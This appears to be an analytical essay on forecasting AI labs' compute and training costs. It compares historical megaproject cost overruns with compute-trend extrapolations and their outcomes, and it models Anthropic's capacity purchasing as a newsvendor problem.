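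Many of the plants also produced less than their designers had promised. Companies normally assumed output of at least 85% of design capacity, but 22 of the 43 plants with production records missed that level in the second half of their first year. Almost a quarter produced less than half of their design capacity. A research forecast can therefore be too optimistic about performance as well as cost if it assumes that the project will work as intended once the money is spent.

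### Whether forecasters learned

Weapons forecasts outside RAND's sample were about as bad. Peck and Scherer (1962), in *The Weapons Acquisition Process*, examined twelve weapons programmes and seven commercial developments. Developing the weapons cost 3.2 times the original forecast on average, though it took only about 36% longer than planned. Programmes with longer delays also tended to run further over budget. Williamson, in a review of research on weapons schedules, gives the correlation as 0.57, so delay accounts for roughly a third of the variation in cost overruns. A lab that rents its clusters by the month would expect some link of this kind, since each month of delay adds another month's rent.

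RAND researchers who studied fifteen weapons of the 1960s in 1970 found that the average error in cost estimates had fallen since the 1950s because the newer programmes were shorter and less ambitious. Errors on comparable programmes were about the same in both decades. By the 1970s, RAND's sample of 32 weapons showed cost growth of about 20%.

That improvement did not last. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) calculated average growth in the full cost per weapon, including development, under successive sets of Pentagon purchasing rules. It was 32% for programmes of 1970–1982, 19% for 1983–1989, 36% for 1990–1993, 66% for 1994–2000 and 19% for 2001–2007. IDA found no lasting effect of the reforms in these figures. The figures mostly measure growth from estimates made when full-scale development began, so they leave out the early period in which Marshall and Meckling found the largest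 errors.

The size of a cost overrun depends heavily on which estimate it is measured from. NASA, the US space agency, sets a project's official baseline only after engineers have finished the preliminary design, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, measures overruns from that baseline. According to GAO's *NASA* (2025), 30 of the 53 major projects that had reached at least the last phase of development since 2009 stayed below a 15% overrun. Three projects in the Artemis programme, which aims to return astronauts to the Moon, accounted for nearly $7 billion, almost half of all the overruns.

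Cost overruns are even more concentrated among current projects. In GAO's *NASA* (2026), the 18 projects in development had a combined overrun of about $4.7 billion, and 73% of it came from one crew capsule, Orion, which was about $3.5 billion over its $6.8 billion baseline. Orion flew in April 2026 and will drop out of next year's figures, so NASA's record will improve sharply even if its forecasts become no more accurate.

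Cancelled work also makes the record of cost forecasts look better than it is. NASA had reported no overrun on a new mobile launch tower when it halted construction in February 2026, but GAO calculated that the contractor's costs could have exceeded the amount allowed in the baseline by more than $100 million.

### Four famous programmes

People often cite the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon landings as a precedent for building very advanced AI. The table compares those two with the Human Genome Project and the James Webb Space Telescope. It uses US consumer prices to convert each actual cost to prices in the year of the estimate. An aerospace price index would probably give somewhat lower ratios of actual to estimated cost for Apollo and the telescope.

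| Programme | Estimate | Actual cost at the same prices | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $0.5 billion (1942) | about $1.75 billion | 3.5 |
| Apollo, engineers' estimate | $7–12 billion (1961) | about $23 billion | 1.9–3.3 |
| Apollo, estimate given to Congress | $20 billion (1961) | about $23 billion | 1.2 |
| Human Genome Project | $3 billion (1990) | $2.7 billion | 0.9 |
| James Webb Space Telescope | $1 billion (late 1990s) | about $7 billion | 7 |

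President Roosevelt approved full-scale production of material for atomic bombs in December 1942, under a plan that listed costs of about $500 million. The project had spent $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. Its physicists did not know which way of making the material would work, so the Army built plants for three methods of enriching uranium as well as reactors to make plutonium. The sites for these plants and reactors, Oak Ridge and Hanford, accounted for about 84% of the spending, compared with about 4% for Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs.

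Apollo's engineers also underestimated costs, but NASA's administrator, James Webb, expected them to. Accounts of the figure they gave him range from $7 billion to $12 billion, and he raised it to $20 billion because he thought nobody could foresee everything a Moon landing would require. Even $12 billion was only about half the eventual cost. Merrow and colleagues later found that estimates for plants still in research and development also averaged about half the final cost, so Webb's allowance was about the right size. NASA also saved money by cancelling the last three planned landings.

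The Human Genome Project cost less than its planners expected and delivered its sequence in 2003, two years early. In 1990 nobody could read three billion letters of DNA at an acceptable price, so the plan depended on sequencing becoming much cheaper. By late 2002 the project's laboratories were paying less than 9 cents per finished letter, against a target of 25 cents. They were repeating one operation on an enormous scale, so they could bring in a better machine partway through and save money on all the remaining work. About 8% of the genome was still missing in 2003, and scientists did not fill the gaps until 2022.

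The telescope NASA named after Webb involved no such repetition. Fox News, covering a GAO audit in 2019, put the first estimates as low as $1 billion, for a launch in 2007, and the latest at $9.6 billion, for a launch in 2021, which took place that December. Measured against NASA's official 2008 baseline of about $5 billion, the cost only doubled. The telescope's parts had to fold up for launch, open in space and work together where no astronaut could repair them. GAO blamed problems with assembling and testing the telescope for much of the 27.6% overrun across NASA's projects in 2018.

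All four programmes had a fixed goal, so that alone cannot explain why one came in under budget and another cost seven times its first estimate. Falling unit costs clearly helped the genome project, the only one of the four that bought the same thing repeatedly. Freedom to change methods had a less straightforward effect. The genome laboratories could abandon an old technique at little cost, whereas the Manhattan Project built a separate factory for each of several methods, which increased its total cost but made it more likely to finish on time.

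Four cases cannot establish any of this, especially since all four are well known. The Manhattan Project and Apollo are famous because they succeeded. The Superconducting Super Collider, an American particle accelerator, is cited less often as a precedent. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and the estimated total had risen from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion. It would not appear in a table like the one above because it never had a final cost.

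An AI lab has something in common with each of these programmes. It resembles the genome project in that training repeats simple calculations on a huge scale, computing gets cheaper, and researchers can replace a method that disappoints them. But the length of the genome was fixed, whereas a lab that finds a cheaper way to train tends to spend the savings on a more capable model. Its total bill can therefore rise even as the cost of any fixed capability falls.

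Like the Manhattan Project, an AI lab pays for industrial plant before it has settled the science. But if a training method fails, the same chips can usually run the next one, while a uranium plant that doesn't work has very few other uses. A large training run is fragile in some of the same ways as the telescope, but engineers can replace a broken chip and restart from a saved copy.

Doubling the researchers' estimate, as Webb did for Apollo, would be riskier for an AI lab. Webb could do it fairly safely because his $20 billion was a forecast, and Congress still voted NASA's money year by year. A lab that doubles its compute commitments risks the bankruptcy that Amodei described.

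## The case for extrapolation: projections of training compute and cost against outcomes

Training a model, like sequencing the human genome, repeats simple operations on a huge scale. The number of operations in the largest training runs has grown fairly steadily for more than a decade. If that growth is regular enough, a forecaster can estimate how much compute future runs will use by extending the trend, without relying on engineers' plans.

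### Why compute might be unusually forecastable

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Some models match that trend closely. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Fivefold annual growth from there gives about 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3. The estimate for Grok-3 is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both models are in the data behind the trend, so the close match doesn't show that the trend could have forecast Grok-3's compute.

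Chips are also standard goods. A lab knows a chip's speed from the manufacturer and can look up its rental price, whereas a tunnel builder discovers the rock while digging. To estimate the cost of training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, Epoch AI multiplied 246 million hours of H100 time by rental prices of about $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. It then made a second estimate from the chips' depreciation during the run and the price of electricity. Both methods gave $490 million. Both also used the same estimate of chip-hours, so their agreement is evidence about the price of an hour but not about the number of hours.

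Scaling laws give labs a reason to keep buying compute. These are equations, fitted to many smaller training runs, that relate a model's error in predicting text to its training compute. The part of the error that more training can remove typically falls as a power of compute. With an illustrative exponent of 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that part by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A lab can therefore estimate how well a large training run will perform before paying for it, which the builders of pioneer chemical plants could not do for their plants. The lab still has to guess how much customers will pay for the improvement.

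The supply of chips changes slowly and in public view. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected it for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI surpasses human ability by the end of 2027. Dean reasoned that output depended on the factories that make fast memory and package it with processors, whose owners had announced their expansion plans. Production would grow 1.65-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.35-fold, or about 2.2-fold combined. Dean expected output to rise from 5 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of one Nvidia H100) in 2024 to 25 million in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is about sixfold in two years, compared with the fivefold Dean expected, so the error ratio would be about 1.25 from the same starting point.

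Extrapolation is also a kind of outside view, because a trend fitted to finished models already reflects the delays, chip shortages and failed ideas that slowed labs down. But the trend covers only final training runs, not the experiments behind them.

### How analysts fit the trend

Analysts pick the models that used the most compute at the time of their release, plot the logarithm of compute or cost against the release date, and fit a straight line:

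log₁₀ y = a + b × t

Here y is compute or cost, t is the date in years, and 10^b is the growth factor per year. From 276 models released between October 2015 and December 2023, Cottier and colleagues selected the 41 that ranked in the top ten for compute when they were released. The slope b for cost was 0.38, which means cost grew 2.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9).

That interval describes the average growth rate. The cost of a single model can fall far from the trend, since release dates explained 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost. Google does not sell its AI chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost to make. When they excluded models trained on those chips, the estimated growth rate rose to about threefold a year.

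Estimates of growth in training compute have changed since 2018. That year, OpenAI's analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, gives the doubling time as 3.6 months and notes that later work with more data found about six months. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) puts growth since 2010 at 4.4-fold a year, mostly from higher spending.

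| Estimate | What it covers | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Compute, largest runs since 2012 | 11.5-fold | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Compute, notable models since 2010 | 4.4-fold | 5.6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Compute, frontier language models since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | Cost, 2016 to 2023 | 2.4-fold | 9 months |
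| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cost, recent frontier models | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |

Extending OpenAI's trend line from 2018 would have badly overestimated the growth in training compute over the next five years. Growth of 11.5-fold a year compounds to about 200,000-fold over five years, while 4.4-fold a year compounds to about 1,600-fold, which gives an error ratio of 0.008. The line fitted the past well enough, but it was based on only a few years and a small number of models.

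Cost grows more slowly than compute because chips' performance per dollar has risen, by 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the 5-fold yearly growth in compute by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.5-fold. The 2.4-fold estimate covers an earlier period and includes models that don't process language.

### Dated projections and their outcomes

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecast that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. She used the figure to estimate when labs could afford the compute for transformative AI. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked roughly 31 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, what the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. Their median answer was $35 million.

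In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected training costs by multiplying GPT-4's estimated cost of $40 million by 2.4 for each year after its release. That gives $1.1 billion for the start of 2027, which they rounded to $1 billion. They also reported that Dario Amodei expected a single training run to cost close to $1 billion in 2024 and up to $10 billion within the next two years. In April 2025, Dean forecast that the leading lab would finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025 and one of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026, and would spend $40 billion on compute in 2026.

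The outcomes below are based on the largest known training runs. The 2024 outcome is GPT-4.5, which cost about $390 million, and the outcome for later dates is Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The ratios for runs due in 2026 or 2027 are minimums, because a lab may have finished a larger run without disclosing it.

| Forecast | Forecast figure | Estimated outcome | Error ratio |
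|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020), costliest run in 2025 | $1 billion | $490 million | 0.5 |
| Superforecasters (2022), costliest by end of 2024 | $35 million | $390 million | 11 |
| Cottier and colleagues (2024), costliest by start of 2027 | $1 billion | at least $490 million | at least 0.5 |
| Amodei (2024), a run in 2024 | close to $1 billion | $390 million | 0.4 |
| Amodei (2024), a run by 2026 | up to $10 billion | at least $490 million | at least 0.05 |
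| Dean (2025), run finished by May 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.5 |
| Dean (2025), run finished by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | at least 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | at least 0.1 |
| Dean (2025), leading lab's compute spending in 2026 | $40 billion | about $39 billion | 1.0 |

Most of these ratios are below 1, whereas those for railways, dams and weapons are nearly always above 1. The people who followed AI most closely expected larger training runs than outsiders can find. The rows are not independent, though, because four depend on the estimate for Grok 4 and two on the estimate for GPT-4.5.

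Cotra's forecast was in 2020 dollars, and adjusting Grok 4's cost for inflation lowers the ratio of that cost to her forecast to about 0.4. She had also given a conservative figure of $300 million, which would have been slightly too low. But she expected the most expensive run to stay unreleased, and thought that such runs might cost two to eight times as much as published ones. If an unreleased run cost twice as much as Grok 4, her $1 billion forecast was very accurate. By 2022 she had become less confident that there would be a billion-dollar run by 2025.

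The superforecasters' main mistake was misjudging how much the most expensive training run had already cost. Dean dates GPT-4's training to mid-2022, so OpenAI had probably finished the $40 million run before the tournament closed in October, but it did not announce the model until the following March. Hadshar reports that many forecasters estimated the current record and added a modest multiplier, which could not work unless they knew the record. Extrapolating from GPT-4's true date and cost at 2.4-fold growth a year would have given about $330 million by the end of 2024, for an error ratio of 1.2. That calculation benefits from hindsight, because Cottier and colleagues measured the growth rate later, using data that included GPT-4. The superforecasters' own error ratio is also uncertain and could be anywhere from 6 to 14, because Epoch AI's published figures for GPT-4.5 range from roughly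 $200 million to a little under $500 million.

Amodei knew far more than the superforecasters did, yet his figure for 2024 looks too high. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million that year on the final training runs of all its released models combined. Anthropic told Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei may have had a broader cost in mind. If he meant clusters rather than training runs, his larger figure was reached on time, since Epoch AI estimates that the hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster cost nearly $10 billion.

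How accurate the projection by Cottier and colleagues looks depends on the date of the check. Extending their trend to July 2025 gives about $305 million, and Grok 4 cost $490 million, so the ratio of actual to projected cost was 1.6. The known record then stopped rising. Poleg tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database in *The price of the frontier*, and in July 2026 that run had still cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4. With costs growing 2.4-fold a year, a final ratio of 0.5 would mean that the projection was about nine months early.

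Dean overestimated the training runs but came close on spending. OpenAI was spending roughly $13 billion a year in mid-2025, which would reach $39 billion by mid-2026 if it tripled annually. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, or close to $40 billion a year. Another table in Dean's forecast gives $30 billion for 2026, and Anthropic's annual rate would be 1.3 times that figure.

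The difference between runs and spending probably comes from how labs divide their compute. Dean assumed that 40% of compute would go to training runs through 2026. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that final runs took about 7% of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. Dean also expected computing power to cost less than it did, at $25,000 per H100-equivalent in 2025 and $20,000 in 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts the cost of OpenAI's Texas site at $31.2 billion for about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or nearly $31,000 each.

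### How uncertain the largest runs are

Few labs now publish the numbers needed to check these projections. When a lab discloses a model's size and training data, or its chips and training time, Epoch AI calculates compute directly. Otherwise it estimates compute from the model's test scores, using the relationship between the two in models whose compute it knows. When tested on those models, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% interval for the error ran from 1.1 to 5. The method doesn't work for reasoning models, which use extra compute when they answer, so Epoch had no estimate for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

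Estimates of training compute can differ widely by method. GPT-4.5's test scores imply 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Epoch AI's ranges for its chips and training time imply about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilisation, three times as much. Epoch AI gives its lowest confidence grade to the figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

xAI may hold the record partly because it talks more about its hardware than its rivals do. Even so, Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 rely on public statements from the company that it describes as often vague. The list that names Grok 4 as the largest known run is also out of date on data centres, so Epoch AI may have identified a bigger run since. Epoch AI has projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and scoring that will be difficult for the same reason.

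The size of data centres at least limits what labs could have done in secret. A hundred days at Abilene, at 30% utilisation, would yield about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times Grok 4's total. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* says the company trained GPT-5.5 there. At $2 per H100-equivalent hour, a $1 billion run would need only a fifth of the site for those hundred days, so Cottier and colleagues' projection may well have come true already.

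Dean's forecast of a 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP run by February 2026 is less plausible. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, 2025) estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month in December 2025, or 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month. Dean's run would therefore have taken the world's largest data centre about eight months at a capacity it had only just reached. A lab could have combined several sites, but the forecast was almost certainly too high. Amodei's forecast of a $10 billion run by 2026 was also almost certainly too high, if he meant the cost of the run alone. At the same hourly price, that run would occupy all 1.5 million H100-equivalents at xAI's Colossus 2, the largest known data centre in November 2026, for more than four months.

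### Forecasters against simple rules

In 2025 the tournament's organisers scored the 38 of its 172 questions that had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat trend extrapolation.

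The result is stronger evidence for extrapolation in general than for extrapolating training costs. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Training costs grow several-fold a year, so the no-change rule would badly underestimate them. The institute says its AI questions covered benchmarks and "other AI progress indicators" but does not say whether they included the cost of the largest experiment, so the published score may not include the superforecasters' 11-fold miss.

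The superforecasters were also too cautious about other AI results. On average, they gave a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems achieved on three language and mathematics benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Experts gave those results a 24.6% chance. But the superforecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. A general tendency to expect too much or too little progress would not explain both errors.

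### GPT-5 and the move to post-training

OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the change to a cheaper way of improving models.

Labs train a model in two stages. In pre-training it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and in post-training it learns to be useful, for example by practising problems with checkable answers. Pre-training had typically used about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found methods for "reasoning models" that made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a lab using these methods could reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training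 compute. It illustrates this with a lab that spends $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to match a model that had needed $200 million and $2 million.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, specially prepared training problems and time, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. OpenAI was also short of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that the company had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of the year. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP lasting 100 days would take about 390,000 H100s at 30% utilisation, leaving few for customers and experiments.

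GPT-5 was the most visible of many leading models trained with less compute than the trend implied. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while fivefold annual growth would have meant about 56 times. The trend still held because it tracks the models trained with the most compute, which are not always the best ones. According to Epoch AI, for example, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much compute as GPT-4 without clearly outperforming rivals. A lab that had used the trend to estimate the training run it needed to stay competitive would have planned one nearly twenty times too large.

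It would not necessarily have bought too many chips. OpenAI's spending on research compute was still rising fast because the new methods required so much experimentation. The discovery changed how labs used their compute more than how much they wanted, so a forecast of total spending could still be accurate even if the forecast of the largest training run was badly wrong.

Epoch AI expected the pause to be short because labs were increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months. Further increases would then take as much compute as scaling up the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but there is no public estimate of its training compute, so the prediction can't be checked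 yet.

### Longer lead times

Even if labs return to the old trend, they may be unable to follow it for long. Epoch AI has argued that every tenfold increase in the scale of a lab's compute adds about a year to the lead time, the delay between planning a project and deploying the result. Larger orders run into slower parts of the supply chain:

| Lab's investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
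|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

The argument also depends on how investors behave. Epoch AI expects them to increase compute about tenfold at a time and wait for revenue from each step before paying for the next, because a wrong bet on a thousandfold increase would be ruinous. Longer lead times would therefore delay both the hardware and the revenue investors are waiting for. When Epoch AI made this argument, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive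 around 2030, but growing lead times would push it back to around 2035.

Construction has gone roughly as the table suggests. Epoch AI finds that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in about two years. xAI built the original Colossus in 122 days, so a determined company can sometimes build much faster. Epoch AI expected growth in labs' compute spending to slow from 2.2-fold a year, but this had not happened by late 2026, when Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Labs have also committed money sooner than the argument assumes. Anthropic signed its $630 billion of infrastructure contracts long before it could know what most of that capacity would earn.

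Training runs could keep growing for a while even if a lab's total compute grew more slowly, because the lab could give them a larger share of it and run them for longer. Epoch AI found that training times have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but it estimates that runs longer than about nine months waste money, since a lab that started later could use better chips and algorithms. If the trend continues, training times will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029.

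The limit on training time matters because single data centres are not growing fast enough to sustain the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. The capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. If runs also last 1.4 times longer each year, compute can grow about 4.6-fold a year, close to the trend. Once runs stop getting longer, a lab would have to link several sites or accept growth nearer 3.3-fold.

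The world's supply of chips is a further limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, so they could grow by taking a larger share. Epoch AI notes that once their share is large, their growth will depend on total chip production. Production has been rising 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of the training trend.

Longer lead times also make extrapolation less accurate, because a lab has to order further ahead and errors in the growth rate compound. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of the largest runs grows between 2.0-fold and 2.9-fold a year. If the largest run costs $1 billion today, the largest should cost between $2 billion and $2.9 billion in one year, and between $8 billion and $24 billion in three years.

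## The case that demand is the main uncertainty: how Anthropic plans its compute

Managers at a lab largely decide how much to spend on compute, whereas trend extrapolation treats compute as something that grows at its own pace. But they don't control whether customers will pay enough to cover that spending. On this third view, revenue is the hard thing to forecast, and labs misjudge how much compute they need mainly because they misjudge demand.

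### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei has made the case in the most detail, first at the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025 and then in his February 2026 interview with Patel. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, he said at DealBook that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years, from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $8 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He described a "cone of uncertainty" in which he didn't know whether 2026 would bring $20 billion or $50 billion, yet already had to order compute for 2027. Buying too little would send customers to competitors, and buying too much might bankrupt Anthropic.

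A rise from zero can't be expressed as a multiple, so the tenfold trend consists of two annual steps at one company. That is far less evidence than the decade of training runs behind the compute trend.

In February Amodei distinguished technical uncertainty from economic uncertainty. He had a hunch that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. He was much less sure how soon trillions of dollars in revenue would follow, and mentioned delays of one, two and even five years. Patel asked why anyone who expected this wouldn't buy all the compute available. Amodei answered that a lab that bought for continued tenfold growth would be counting on annual revenue of $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and would fail if growth was fivefold ($250 billion) or came a year late ($100 billion). The contracts would also last about five years, so $1 trillion of compute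 a year would be a $5 trillion obligation.

Amodei's best-known example, in which a lab goes bankrupt even with $800 billion of revenue, is harsher than necessary because it assumes that the lab spends as much on compute as it hopes to earn. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about $2.07 of revenue per dollar of compute. At that ratio, a lab expecting $1 trillion of revenue would need about $480 billion of compute a year. It could pay for that with $800 billion of revenue, but not with $250 billion or $100 billion. The argument therefore holds if growth is slower or comes a year late, but not if revenue is only 20% below the forecast.

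Amodei also had a commercial reason to present lower spending as prudence, though this doesn't affect his arithmetic. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's plan to spend $50 billion on American infrastructure with the $200 billion that Amazon expected to invest in 2026 alone. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing" (from "you only live once") and suggested that they had not done the arithmetic.

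### How much capacity to buy

Operations researchers have a standard model for this kind of order, called the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor buys papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one, and cannot return unsold copies. Let r be the revenue from a unit that sells and c its cost. An extra unit earns r − c if there is a customer for it and loses c if there isn't, so it is worth buying as long as:

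P(demand exceeds capacity) × r > c

The vendor should stop when the two sides are equal. At that point, capacity covers demand up to this percentile:

(r − c) ÷ r

If a newspaper costs the vendor $1 and sells for $4, the vendor should buy enough copies to meet demand on 75% of days.

For Anthropic's second quarter, the formula gives (11.6 − 5.6) ÷ 11.6, or about the 52nd percentile. A lab with those margins should buy slightly more compute than its median forecast requires. Amodei didn't mention this model, so the calculation is an illustration, not a description of Anthropic's method.

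We can convert the percentile to dollars by assuming that Amodei's $20 billion and $50 billion were the 10th and 90th percentiles of his revenue forecast, and that the logarithm of revenue follows a bell curve. The median is then $31.6 billion, and the 52nd percentile is about $32 billion.

Amodei's own rule would have allowed Anthropic to buy more compute than the newsvendor formula recommends, although it sounds much more cautious. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* quotes him as wanting to buy only as much compute as Anthropic could pay for "even in the 10th percentile" scenario. Revenue of $20 billion could pay for at most $20 billion of compute. At $2.07 of revenue per dollar of compute, that would support about $41 billion of revenue, which is the 77th percentile on the assumed curve. In practice, some of the $20 billion would have to pay staff. Amodei was presumably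 referring to this gap between what compute costs and the revenue it can support when he said that his margins determine how much buffer he has.

### Training, lost customers and bankruptcy

The simple formula doesn't work when a lab spends heavily on training, because training compute earns nothing until the new model is on sale. By Tully's account, Anthropic earned about 70 cents per dollar of compute in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate the formula gives a negative percentile, which would imply that Anthropic should have bought no compute. Two quarters later, it was earning three times as much per dollar.

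Counting only the compute that serves customers raises the right percentile. Amodei gave Patel a stylised example in which $50 billion of such compute supports $150 billion of revenue, which puts the right percentile at the 67th. Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion, which would raise the percentile to the 85th. Kahn's figure for research computing in the same period, $9.7 billion, is hard to reconcile with Tully's quarterly figures, so the split between serving and research is doubtful.

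Unlike a vendor's unsold newspapers, a lab's unsold compute is still useful. Amodei told Patel that a lab chooses its total compute first, and demand then determines how much is left for research. If demand is lower than expected, the lab loses money but trains stronger models. Higher demand makes it profitable but leaves little compute for research. Amodei says research has steeply diminishing returns, so spare compute is worth less in research than it cost, though it is still worth something. Its resale value would fall if demand were lower than expected at every lab at once.

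Turning customers away can cost a lab more than the missed sale, because they may stay with a competitor, so the lab has a reason to buy extra compute in advance. That reason is weaker if the lab can rent chips at short notice. It can then serve some of those customers and lose only the difference between the short-term price and the contract price.

The table shows how much these changes matter. In the formulas, s is the value of an unsold unit, p is the later profit lost with each missed sale, and k is the short-term price of a unit. All three values are invented.

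| Assumption | Formula | Percentile of demand to buy for |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026, no changes | (r − c) ÷ r | 52nd |
| Unsold compute is worth half its cost in research | (r − c) ÷ (r − s) | 68th |
| Each missed dollar of sales also loses a dollar of later profit | (r − c + p) ÷ (r + p) | 76th |
| Short-term compute is always available at 1.5 times the contract price | (k − c) ÷ k | 33rd |

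Bankruptcy is the hardest factor to add to the newsvendor model. The newsvendor trades every day, so losses on bad days and profits on good days even out. A lab that overbuys on five-year contracts may go bankrupt before it can benefit from a better forecast, so it should buy less than the amount that maximizes average profit.

The financing can make this worse. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If sales were weak, Anthropic could then lose access to funding just when it needed the money. The Broadcom notes pay Anthropic's chip rent, and their 9% interest compounds instead of being paid in cash as it comes due. This reduces early cash payments, but a debt compounding at 9% grows by 54% in five years.

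Depending on which of these factors a lab includes, the right percentile could be anywhere from the 33rd to the 85th. On the assumed curve for 2026, that range corresponds to enough capacity for $27 billion to $46 billion of revenue. By the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was running at an annual rate of $68 billion. Every version of the rule would have left it short of capacity, so the demand forecast mattered more than the choice of rule.

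### The surge of 2026

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion roughly one quarter later. In May 2026, at the company's Code with Claude developer conference, Amodei said that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter "if you were to annualize it". This means that they roughly tripled in the quarter, and would grow about 80-fold if they tripled every quarter for a year (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81).

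News coverage of the talk mostly reported that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth. VentureBeat quotes Amodei as saying that the company tried to "plan very well for a world of 10x growth per year". But CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*, a transcribed clip with a link to the video, quotes him as saying that Anthropic had planned for "anything from it only grows a little to it grows 10x", which makes tenfold growth the top of the range. This version also fits better with what Amodei told Patel in February, that Anthropic's purchases "won't capture the full 10x a year". The company had probably bought less than tenfold growth would have required.

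Quarterly results show how far revenue exceeded even that upper limit. The table compares them with a path that starts at an annual rate of $10 billion in January 2026 and grows tenfold over the year, measured at the middle of each quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Annual rate | Annual rate on the tenfold path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion | $13.3 billion | 1.4 |
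| Second | $11.6 billion | $46.2 billion | $23.7 billion | 1.9 |
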